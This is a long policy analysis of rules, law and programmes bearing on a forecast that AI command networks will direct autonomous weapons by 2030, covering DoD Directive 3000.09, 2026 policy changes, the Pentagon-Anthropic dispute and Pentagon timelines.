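The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it chooses and attacks its own targets, even if a supervisor can stop it. This covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has chosen would be semi-autonomous.

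The directive requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, on the grounds that the right level depends on the circumstances. The judgement doesn't have to concern each shot, so a commander who decides when, where and why to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgement. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

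Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops can use it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

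Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Petraeus's air-defence example would qualify if the network protected a military base from drones, but it is less clear whether a whole city counts as an "installation". The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover an AI system that only drafts plans. The directive therefore poses no obstacle to the weak reading of the forecast, but an offensive network would need the signatures.

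It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no project had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were still refusing to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. Congress now requires a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver. Lawmakers should therefore learn about an approved network even if it is not made public.

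### Changes to the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI along with rigorous testing. An update may have changed some of the 2023 details, but the order doesn't call for ending the senior review or the standard of human judgement.

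Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the short deadline. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that an enemy could trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident. If American drones hit an ally's troops, the ally might close its bases to American forces. Because the network would be of little use without bases, even someone who shares Petraeus's enthusiasm has good reason to support careful testing.

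A Senate committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would put the main protections, the review and the standard of human judgement, into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It would also require systems to record how they select targets. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the military might have learned from such a record whether AI had helped to find the target.

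The draft's most important provision for the forecast requires that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene. Petraeus and Flanagan want machines to keep fighting after jamming has cut them off, which the provision would prohibit if it requires supervision at all times. It would change little if it requires only that the system accept commands when the link works. The second interpretation seems more likely because the committee broadly endorsed autonomous weapons, but the wording is open to dispute. Congress could also drop the provision from the final bill.

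### One approval and many attacks

Suppose a commander approves attacks on armoured vehicles in a corridor 20 kilometres long for the next six hours, and a network then picks each vehicle and sends a drone to destroy it. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank or a general class of vehicle isn't. The commander has approved only a general class, so the network is an autonomous weapon system. It needs the senior review because it isn't defending a base.

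The officials could well approve it, since the directive calls for limits on area and time. But a headquarters that already had a network with a human in the loop couldn't remove the approval step without a new review, because any change that makes a weapon autonomous requires one.

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the operation is worth fighting | Commander | Before launch |
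| Which kinds of vehicle the drones may attack, where and for how long | Commander | Before launch |
| How sure the software must be before it attacks | Engineers, or the commander if the software allows it | Possibly months before launch |
| Whether an object is an armoured vehicle | Network | Seconds before the attack |
| Whether civilians are too close | Network, unless a rule refers the question to a person | Seconds before the attack |
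| Whether to stop | Supervisor | At any time, if the link works |

The commander has exercised judgement over the operation but not over any particular vehicle. That probably satisfies the directive. Whether it is enough to protect civilians depends on how accurate the commander's assumptions about the corridor remain over six hours.

Approving an attack on one formation instead of a whole class of targets doesn't always avoid the problem. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could by then be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Drones that searched the whole area would in effect be hunting any tank they could find, although the commander had approved attacks only on the original formation. The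 directive doesn't make clear whether this is allowed.

It is also written for weapons, whereas Petraeus forecasts networks that direct them. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system and updating the definition of an autonomous weapon to match. This makes sense because a reviewer who examined only the weapons could miss the software that chooses their targets.

### Whether approving a strike means judging it

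Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that even when AI agents wait for a person's approval, that person may have little left to decide. Her argument is about agents that combine intelligence and manage battles, which is much of what Petraeus expects AI staff officers to do. She acknowledges that it's unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language, and she thinks language-model agents may be the only way to build it.

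Davidovic first argues that AI agents, unlike older software, can take what she calls initiative. Conventional software might ask an operator for help whenever its confidence in a target falls below 80 per cent. An agent can instead send another drone to look, or accept a lower score because it has stored data showing that shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last week. The agent also interprets its orders. If a commander tells it to keep control of the air over a sector, it works out what that involves and changes its priorities as new aircraft appear. It may even interpret a rule about when to consult a person.

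She then proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement should be a key part of any ordinary explanation of why a force hit one target and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. If an agent chooses the evidence, the commander's signature likewise explains very little about why the force hit that target.

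Commanders have always delegated both initiative and interpretation to people, though. An intelligence officer decides which of 300 reports the general will see, and a captain with orders to hold a ridge works out how to do it. Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can interpret it. Davidovic's own analogy has the same problem, because the police officer in it is human. If choosing the evidence takes the decision away from the person who signs, then human staffs have been doing this to generals for 200 years.

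Delegating to an intelligence officer still differs from delegating to an agent, because an officer who leaves out a report has made a judgement knowing the law, and a court can question or punish that officer. No person makes that judgement when an agent leaves the report out, and the reason the agent gives may have little to do with what caused the omission. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest if the aim of human judgement is to hold someone responsible. If the aim is to kill fewer civilians, it matters more whether the agent or the officer makes fewer mistakes, and experiments are needed to find that out.

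Davidovic is right that nobody could follow all of an agent's choices as it made them, but she goes too far when she concludes that agents make the human presence in their part of the kill chain ineffectual "in almost any sense". Staff could check a random sample of the reports that the agent discards. If 5 per cent of the discarded reports contained something the commander needed, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. The check would come too late for some strikes, but it would soon expose a bad filter.

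She considers a ban on such agents but thinks it unrealistic. Of her other proposals, the most useful for a command network is to include rules that no language model interprets. For example, a simple check on coordinates could enforce Petraeus and Flanagan's 500-metre limit around hospitals after the agent has finished reasoning, though it would work only for hospitals on the map.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

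The law of armed conflict imposes duties on people and states, not on machines. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. They must also call off a strike if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive.

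Distinction is the easiest of these duties for the network in the corridor, because an enemy tank is a military target wherever it is. But the law protects people who are surrendering, and a crew climbing out with their hands up is much harder to recognise in a blurry video than a tank is.

Proportionality is harder still, because it compares unlike things and the answer changes with the battle. Destroying a tank may justify some risk to a nearby farmhouse if the tank is about to break through a defensive line, but may not if it has broken down and the front is quiet. A commander can avoid many of these judgements by forbidding all attacks near houses, though this lets some lawful targets escape.

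The duty of precaution is especially hard to meet over a long time window. If refugees start using the road in the third hour, somebody has to notice and stop the attacks. A supervisor with a working link could do this. Without the link, the network would have to detect the change itself, or the commander would have to choose a window so short that the traffic on the road was unlikely to change.

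Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. If the whole six-hour operation is a single attack, the commander may be able to make the legal judgements once, before launch. If every strike is a separate attack, somebody has to make them again for each vehicle, which a commander who has approved only a class of target can't do. The middle reading of the forecast is much easier to defend if the operation counts as one attack. The strong reading is hard to defend either way, because the commander can foresee very little of what a network will attack when it chooses among vehicles, troops and headquarters across a whole campaign.

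### Who is responsible when a network makes a mistake

Suppose the network destroys a school bus that it has classified as an armoured vehicle. If the strike broke the law, the state whose forces fired is responsible, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Convicting an individual is harder because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who used an approved system within its limits may have had neither. The engineers didn't choose where the system was used, and the supervisor may have seen only a label on a screen.

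Human Rights Watch (2023) said the directive does not adequately address accountability and other problems. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first formation of tanks as a target would be responsible for what the swarm did after the tanks scattered. Davidovic adds that language models make the problem worse because nobody can fully reconstruct why an agent interpreted an order as it did.

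The American government holds the chain of command accountable for the use of autonomous weapons. People who authorise, direct or operate one must do so with appropriate care and obey the law of war. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in its introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) that the June memorandum also places accountability for AI with commanders rather than outside regulators. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it is unfair to blame a commander for an error that neither the tests nor the screen revealed.

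Networks could widen the gap in responsibility, but it already exists, because honest mistakes by human soldiers often end without a conviction. Networks could also make mistakes easier to trace, because software can log every sensor reading and score, which an officer can't do. The records that the Senate committee wants might therefore improve accountability more than a better definition of "autonomous" would.

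### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's members agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and later set up a group of government experts. The UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reports that disagreements, including over how to define these weapons, have hindered the talks.

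The experts began the last year of their mandate with a draft text, dated 18 December 2025, that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with the law. The draft doesn't specify when a person must exercise that judgement. Davidovic sees growing agreement that they can do so before anyone launches the weapon, which would allow the preset limits that Petraeus and Flanagan favour.

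The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough and have resisted a new treaty. China says it supports a ban, but it has defined the weapons to be banned so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. Among other criteria, a weapon must be impossible to stop once launched and able to expand its own abilities. A growing number of other states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

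In one of the clearest proposals, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people. It would allow others within strict limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. Under these rules, the network in the corridor might be lawful because it attacks only armoured vehicles, and only for a few hours, but a network that also hunted soldiers on foot would be banned. The proposal would therefore permit some versions of the middle reading but rule out the strong one.

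A treaty on autonomous weapons could take effect by 2030 if enough states wanted one. The ban on cluster munitions came into force in 2010, just over two years after its supporters agreed on the text. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and they are among the countries most able to build the networks Petraeus expects. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would put pressure on them but not bind them.

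### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding which missions were acceptable. The contract ended in what Good Morning America (2026) called "public battles" over these two uses. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to a legal fight.

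The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, observers largely see this rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A court could still rule in Anthropic's favor on the label, but a supplier that insists on similar limits now risks losing its government business.

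The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a reasonable concern. A commander can't depend on a network that a company might switch off during a battle. But a contract term that both sides agree on in advance is different from a hidden switch, and a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails. They also applied different standards. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon may field an autonomous weapon after a review, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled it out altogether.

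Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons still allowed Claude to help with targeting in Iran, where officers approved the strikes. If Davidovic is right, agents can also displace human judgement during targeting, before officers approve a strike, and the ban doesn't address this. The dispute is unlikely to delay the AI networks Petraeus forecasts by much, because the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. A refusal by all the leading developers would be a more serious obstacle.

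### Whether the rules would survive a major war

Written rules don't fully predict what the Pentagon does, even now. Officials admit that its AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which reported a congressional watchdog's findings. In a war with China, nearly any useful weapon could qualify for a waiver for urgent military need.

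Some rules have collapsed in major wars and others have held. In the 1930s the United States and other naval powers agreed that submarines should not normally sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. In the same war, the main armies in Europe did not use poison gas in battle, partly because each side feared retaliation.

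The submarine rule failed largely because obeying it made submarines much less useful and much easier to sink. If requiring human approval handicaps armed forces as much as Petraeus and Flanagan believe, they will probably abandon the requirement as quickly as they abandoned the submarine rule. It has a better chance of lasting if the handicap is small outside air defence. Fear of retaliation protects the requirement less than it protected the ban on gas, because an enemy can't easily tell whether a person approved a drone strike.

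The rules will also change before 2030. If the Pentagon reviews the directive every year, it will have several chances to rewrite it by then, so the 2026 text can't show what a commander will be allowed to do in 2030.

Rules made in peacetime affect which weapons a military has when a war begins. If the rules require a network to keep records, refer doubtful targets to a person and attack only within a set zone, engineers will build those features and officers will train with them. The military could quickly remove the need for a person's approval with a software update, but it would then be using a network it had never tested in that form, against an enemy looking for the network's mistakes.

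## Whether 2030 is a realistic date

By the end of 2030, at least one military unit somewhere could well be fighting with a command network like the one Petraeus describes. The American military as a whole is much less likely to be fighting that way by then. The Pentagon's deadlines are early enough to fit his date, but its earlier efforts of this kind ran late or delivered far less than promised. Petraeus's record as a forecaster is mixed.

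### The Pentagon's deadlines

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who answers for the results. Their first demonstrations to military users were due within six months. Three concern fighting. They are Agent Network; Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new tactics; and Ender's Foundry, which builds AI simulations. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't set by law, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

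Agent Network launched in June, within the six months. This suggests that software for staff work can reach headquarters quickly, which supports the weak reading of the forecast, in which agents do only that work. The strategy gives a longer timeline for the larger change, with AI redefining military affairs "over the next decade", which would end in 2036.

Under the middle reading of the forecast, a network runs groups of machines, which requires software that can control many kinds of vehicle at once. The Pentagon's $100 million prize is meant to produce that software. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), it has to turn a commander's speech, text or touch into tasks for the machines. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints and are eliminated if they fail one. Those that succeed can move straight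 to contracts for wider use.

Nobody outside the programme can yet tell how well the software works. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described a six-month contest, which should have ended in about July. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that on 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced, but gave no winners or scores and promised to publish the results when the contest was complete. The problem may have been harder than officials expected, or they may have added more sprints. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group co-sponsors the prize, wants the operator to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which is much harder to test than whether ten drones went where they were sent.

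The Army is also buying its own command network. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the contract will extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps. Counting from October 2026, the five years end in October 2031, so the Army seems to expect the work to continue past 2030.

### A new command by October 2027

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced AutoWarCom on 30 September 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, he wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the powers over equipment and personnel that normally belong to the Army, the Navy and the other services. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the launch. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, details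 the timetable set out in the team's memo of 30 November.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Congress could delay AutoWarCom. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law, and the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander. If Congress passes no legislation, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. The command could then open on time but with less control over what the services buy.

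Opening a headquarters is also much quicker than building the forces it will command. US Cyber Command began operating in May 2010, less than a year after the defence secretary ordered its creation, but its 133 teams weren't all fully operational until May 2018. At the same pace, AutoWarCom's forces would be ready in 2035. They may be ready sooner because the services already have drone units and are setting up organisations to support the new command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo of 1 October orders the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

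A single networked battalion might be enough to count as the "beginning" Petraeus forecast. AutoWarCom would have 39 months from its planned opening to the end of 2030 to produce one, which is tight but possible.

### How much money there is

The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $54.6 billion for one organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Hill's *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the request for drone and counter-drone technology at $74 billion. The larger figure therefore probably includes the smaller one, with much of the remaining $19.4 billion going to defences against drones.

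The two figures also give very different impressions of growth. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the group had a budget of only $225 million the year before. The new figure of $54.6 billion is about 243 times as much, which is an increase of about 24,000 per cent. But Xinhua describes the $74 billion as a tripling of spending on autonomous warfare, which implies that the Pentagon was already spending about $25 billion. Tripling that is still a huge increase, but the 24,000 per cent figure is mostly a result of the group being new and small.

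Both figures are requests, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon gets. Even if Congress approves everything, the money will increase the supply of machines more than it improves the software that commands them. The prize is worth less than 0.2 per cent of the $54.6 billion. The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones after the second contest in its Drone Dominance programme (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). If each of those drones still needs a pilot, buying them will not bring the middle reading any closer to coming true.

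### British and Chinese plans

Petraeus has said that Britain could be positioned to lead. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. With this web, a sensor on a ship or in space could find a target, and a jet, a drone or a cyberattack could then disable it. Matching sensors to weapons is the central job of a command network, and the web could arrive three years late and still meet Petraeus's date of 2030.

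The review didn't promise that software would choose the targets, though, so a finished web could still just help people decide. British forces also need radios that can carry the data. The Ministry of Defence cancelled a central contract for the Army's new battlefield communications system in December 2023, after years of delay.

China has broader plans with later dates. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its leaders aim to have largely modernised the armed forces by 2035. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network uses AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and direct strikes against them. This closely resembles Petraeus's command network, although the reports don't establish how much of the Chinese network works.

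Chinese experts have been less confident about military AI than Chinese slogans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence specialists, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and whether commanders could trust AI. The articles date from 2016 to 2022, and the technology has advanced since, but armies tend to solve problems of data and trust slowly.

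China's great advantage is in manufacturing. It makes more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. That makes it easier for China to supply a network with cheap machines, but it doesn't solve the problems that worried Bresnick's experts.

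### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Even if "hundreds" means 900 and "multiple thousands" means just 2,000, it delivered less than half its target. Nor were the systems very cheap. Steckler reports that most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

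Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy. Replicator had no budget of its own and used money from the services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers from the services picked the drones, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition.

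The Pentagon has since tried to fix some of these problems. It has merged scattered purchasing offices, abolished a slow process for approving requirements, and requested a very large budget for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. AutoWarCom will avoid Replicator's dependence on the military services if it gets the powers Hegseth wants, but it may not get them without legislation from Congress.

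Some recent projects have gone much better. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The company copied an Iranian design that had already worked in war, which removed much of the risk. A command network has no finished model to copy. Replicator is therefore probably the better guide, although buying drones, as it did, was simpler than making different drones fight together.

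### An older attempt to connect every sensor and weapon

The Pentagon has been trying to build something like Petraeus's network since about 2019, under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). It was meant to link sensors and weapons from all the services so that, for example, an Air Force radar could guide an Army missile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the effort closely.

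In 2020 the GAO found that the Air Force had started work on its part of the network without firm requirements, a cost estimate or a plan for getting the technology ready. In January 2023 it reported that the Pentagon still hadn't worked out which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or what it would have to develop. In April 2025, about six years into the effort, the Pentagon still lacked an overall framework to guide its investments and measure progress.

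In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that the effort had delivered a first working version, and headquarters have adopted Maven quickly since then. But after four years the effort's managers couldn't define what they were building, which is a bad sign for finishing a more ambitious programme in the next four.

The record is mainly relevant to a network for the whole military. Much of the difficulty came from getting the Army, the Navy and the Air Force to agree on data and equipment, and a network for a single battalion or the defence of one base needs far less agreement. The GAO's findings therefore cast less doubt on Petraeus's forecast of a "beginning" than on the headline version.

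### Petraeus's complaint about institutions

Petraeus and Flanagan blame institutions more than technology for slow progress. According to Hvylya's summary of their account, the Replicator programme bought hardware without working out how groups of autonomous machines would fight. They warn that the military will have "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare" unless it develops the concepts first, then writes those concepts into doctrine, reorganises units, educates leaders and trains troops to operate with broken communications.

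Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the 2027 budget. It says less than 2 per cent of the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, at most about $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration. It asks Congress to reserve at least 5 per cent, about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design. It also calls for regular reports on how quickly lessons from operations change doctrine, training and purchasing.

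Their best evidence is the Predator, the drone American forces used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping one Predator patrol in the air took nearly 150 people, including pilots, mechanics, linguists and analysts. The Air Force ran short of trained people long before it ran short of aircraft.

The percentage is weaker evidence. Developing doctrine mostly involves people thinking, writing and running exercises, which costs little compared with buying drones. If an officer costs $200,000 a year, $1.1 billion would pay about 5,500 officers for a year, far more than writing a manual requires. The percentage would also roughly double if Congress halved the rest of the budget, even though doctrine would be no better. A better measure would be whether a battalion has tested the doctrine in an exercise, found its faults and rewritten it.

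When Petraeus and Flanagan published their essay in March 2026, no major command was responsible for writing doctrine for autonomous formations, a job AutoWarCom could take on.

Petraeus's complaint about institutions counts against his own date. If the military takes the five steps he recommends one after another, and each takes a year, a programme that starts when AutoWarCom opens will finish in October 2032. The steps can overlap, so 2030 isn't ruled out. But meeting that date would require institutions to change unusually fast, unless they matter less than he believes and a network could arrive without the reforms. His warning about trinkets suggests that he would not think much of such a network.

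### How Petraeus's earlier predictions turned out

Petraeus has made few predictions that are precise enough to check. These five cover both war and technology.

| When | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | The extra brigades in Iraq could leave by the next summer without losing the security gains | The last left in July 2008, and violence stayed well below its peak |
| October 2022 | Russia's bad position on the battlefield in Ukraine was "irreversible" | Ukraine retook Kherson in November, but Russia was advancing again by 2024 |
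| Spring 2023 | Ukraine's coming counteroffensive would be "very impressive" | It stalled far short of the Sea of Azov |
| 2026 | The use of autonomous systems in Ukraine would increase by the end of the year | It did |
| April 2026 | Fully autonomous systems would be possible "within a couple of years" | Open until about April 2028 |

Petraeus's two clearly correct predictions were easier to make than the others, because in 2007 he commanded the forces involved and in 2026 the use of autonomy was already growing. Five cases are also too few to establish a success rate.

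Of Petraeus's mistaken forecasts, the one from 2023 is the most useful for judging the 2030 date. He told CNN that he expected Ukraine's forces to succeed at combined-arms operations, with engineers clearing obstacles while tanks, infantry, artillery and air defences supported one another. Many of the brigades were new and had trained on their Western equipment for only a few months. They ran into deep minefields without enough air support, struggled to coordinate, and soon switched to attacks by small groups of infantry.

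Many other experts made the same mistake, and Petraeus couldn't have known how thick the minefields were. But he overestimated how quickly soldiers could learn to use new equipment together under fire, and they would have to do the same with a command network. That error doesn't show that he is too optimistic about software.

### Other forecasts of military technology

Forecasts of military technology have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. In a 2018 study, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two American defence researchers, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. This is encouraging for Petraeus's forecast, since AI staff officers and command networks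 mostly process information.

The study is limited, though, because Petraeus's forecast requires both that the technology exist by 2030 and that armies reorganise around it. A forecast can be right about the technology but wrong about the reorganisation.

Official targets for unmanned forces have a worse record. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The military missed both targets. By 2015 it had bought thousands of drones and bomb-disposal robots, but hardly any unmanned combat vehicles. The most obvious way for Petraeus to be wrong is the way Congress was, by predicting the right change but expecting it far too soon.

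Predictions vary widely, partly because people are predicting different things. Zaluzhnyi's prediction about targeting in Ukraine was for 2027. In July 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that a quarter to a third of the American military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years, or between 2034 and 2039. A military could fulfil Milley's prediction using remotely controlled machines and no command network. It could fulfil Petraeus's with one networked battalion, even if it had very few robots elsewhere.

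Surveys of AI researchers offer little direct help, because they usually cover what AI will be able to do, and armies may wait years before they allow AI to do it. But they show how fast expectations can change. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A forecast based on how long earlier military technology took could therefore put the date too late.

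### Whether AI can break the pattern

The best reason to expect AI to arrive faster than earlier military technology is that software can improve equipment an army already owns. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so an army could reach several times as many targets with the same number of drones. One company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone.

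Maven improved in a similar way. An official at the agency that ran its image recognition said the software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to Steckler. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct. But no upgrade has ever made an army's artillery 50 times faster, so the history of tanks and aircraft may be a poor guide to software.

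Maven's history is less encouraging, because nine years passed between its founding and its first use in a large war. If the software from the January prize took as long to mature, it would be ready in 2035. It should take less time, because Maven's developers have already solved many data and security problems, and current models are much better than those of 2017.

Faster programming speeds up only part of the work, however. Suppose a network takes five years to bring into use, with one year for writing software and four for radios, testing, doctrine and training. If AI made the programming ten times faster, it would save nearly 11 months. A programme that began in January 2026 would finish in February 2030 instead of January 2031. In this example the programme would meet Petraeus's date only with AI's help, but a one-year delay in training would cancel the gain.

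The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, shows how long the slower steps can take. The Navy awarded an urgent contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew a year later. Development and testing took six more years before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024. After such a quick first flight, it would have been reasonable to expect the helicopter in service much sooner.

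Ukraine has shown that testing can be much shorter. Approving an unmanned system there used to take one to two years and now sometimes takes two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." Dropping a system after it fails works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but it is a dangerous way to test a network that assigns weapons, because the network's first serious failure could be an attack on the army's own troops.

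The Pentagon's plan to deploy new models within 30 days makes testing even harder. If testers need six weeks to evaluate a network with a new model, and a new one arrives every month, each model will be out of date before they finish testing it. The Pentagon also ordered cuts in May 2025 that reduced its central testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent. Having fewer testers may speed up approval at first, but a bad accident could then delay the programme by years.

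Commanders can delay a system even after it passes its tests. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The captain was probably right to be careful in the middle of a fight, but if many commanders did the same, a network could be officially in service in 2030 and still switched off in most units.

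Steckler expects these barriers to slow the military considerably in peacetime or a limited war. A total war with China would remove many of them, because political leaders would spend freely, shorten reviews and accept more failures. The rest would still cause delays. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, but the first didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could use them consistently. A war that began in 2029 might therefore produce a command network in 2031, unless the military had already built most of it.

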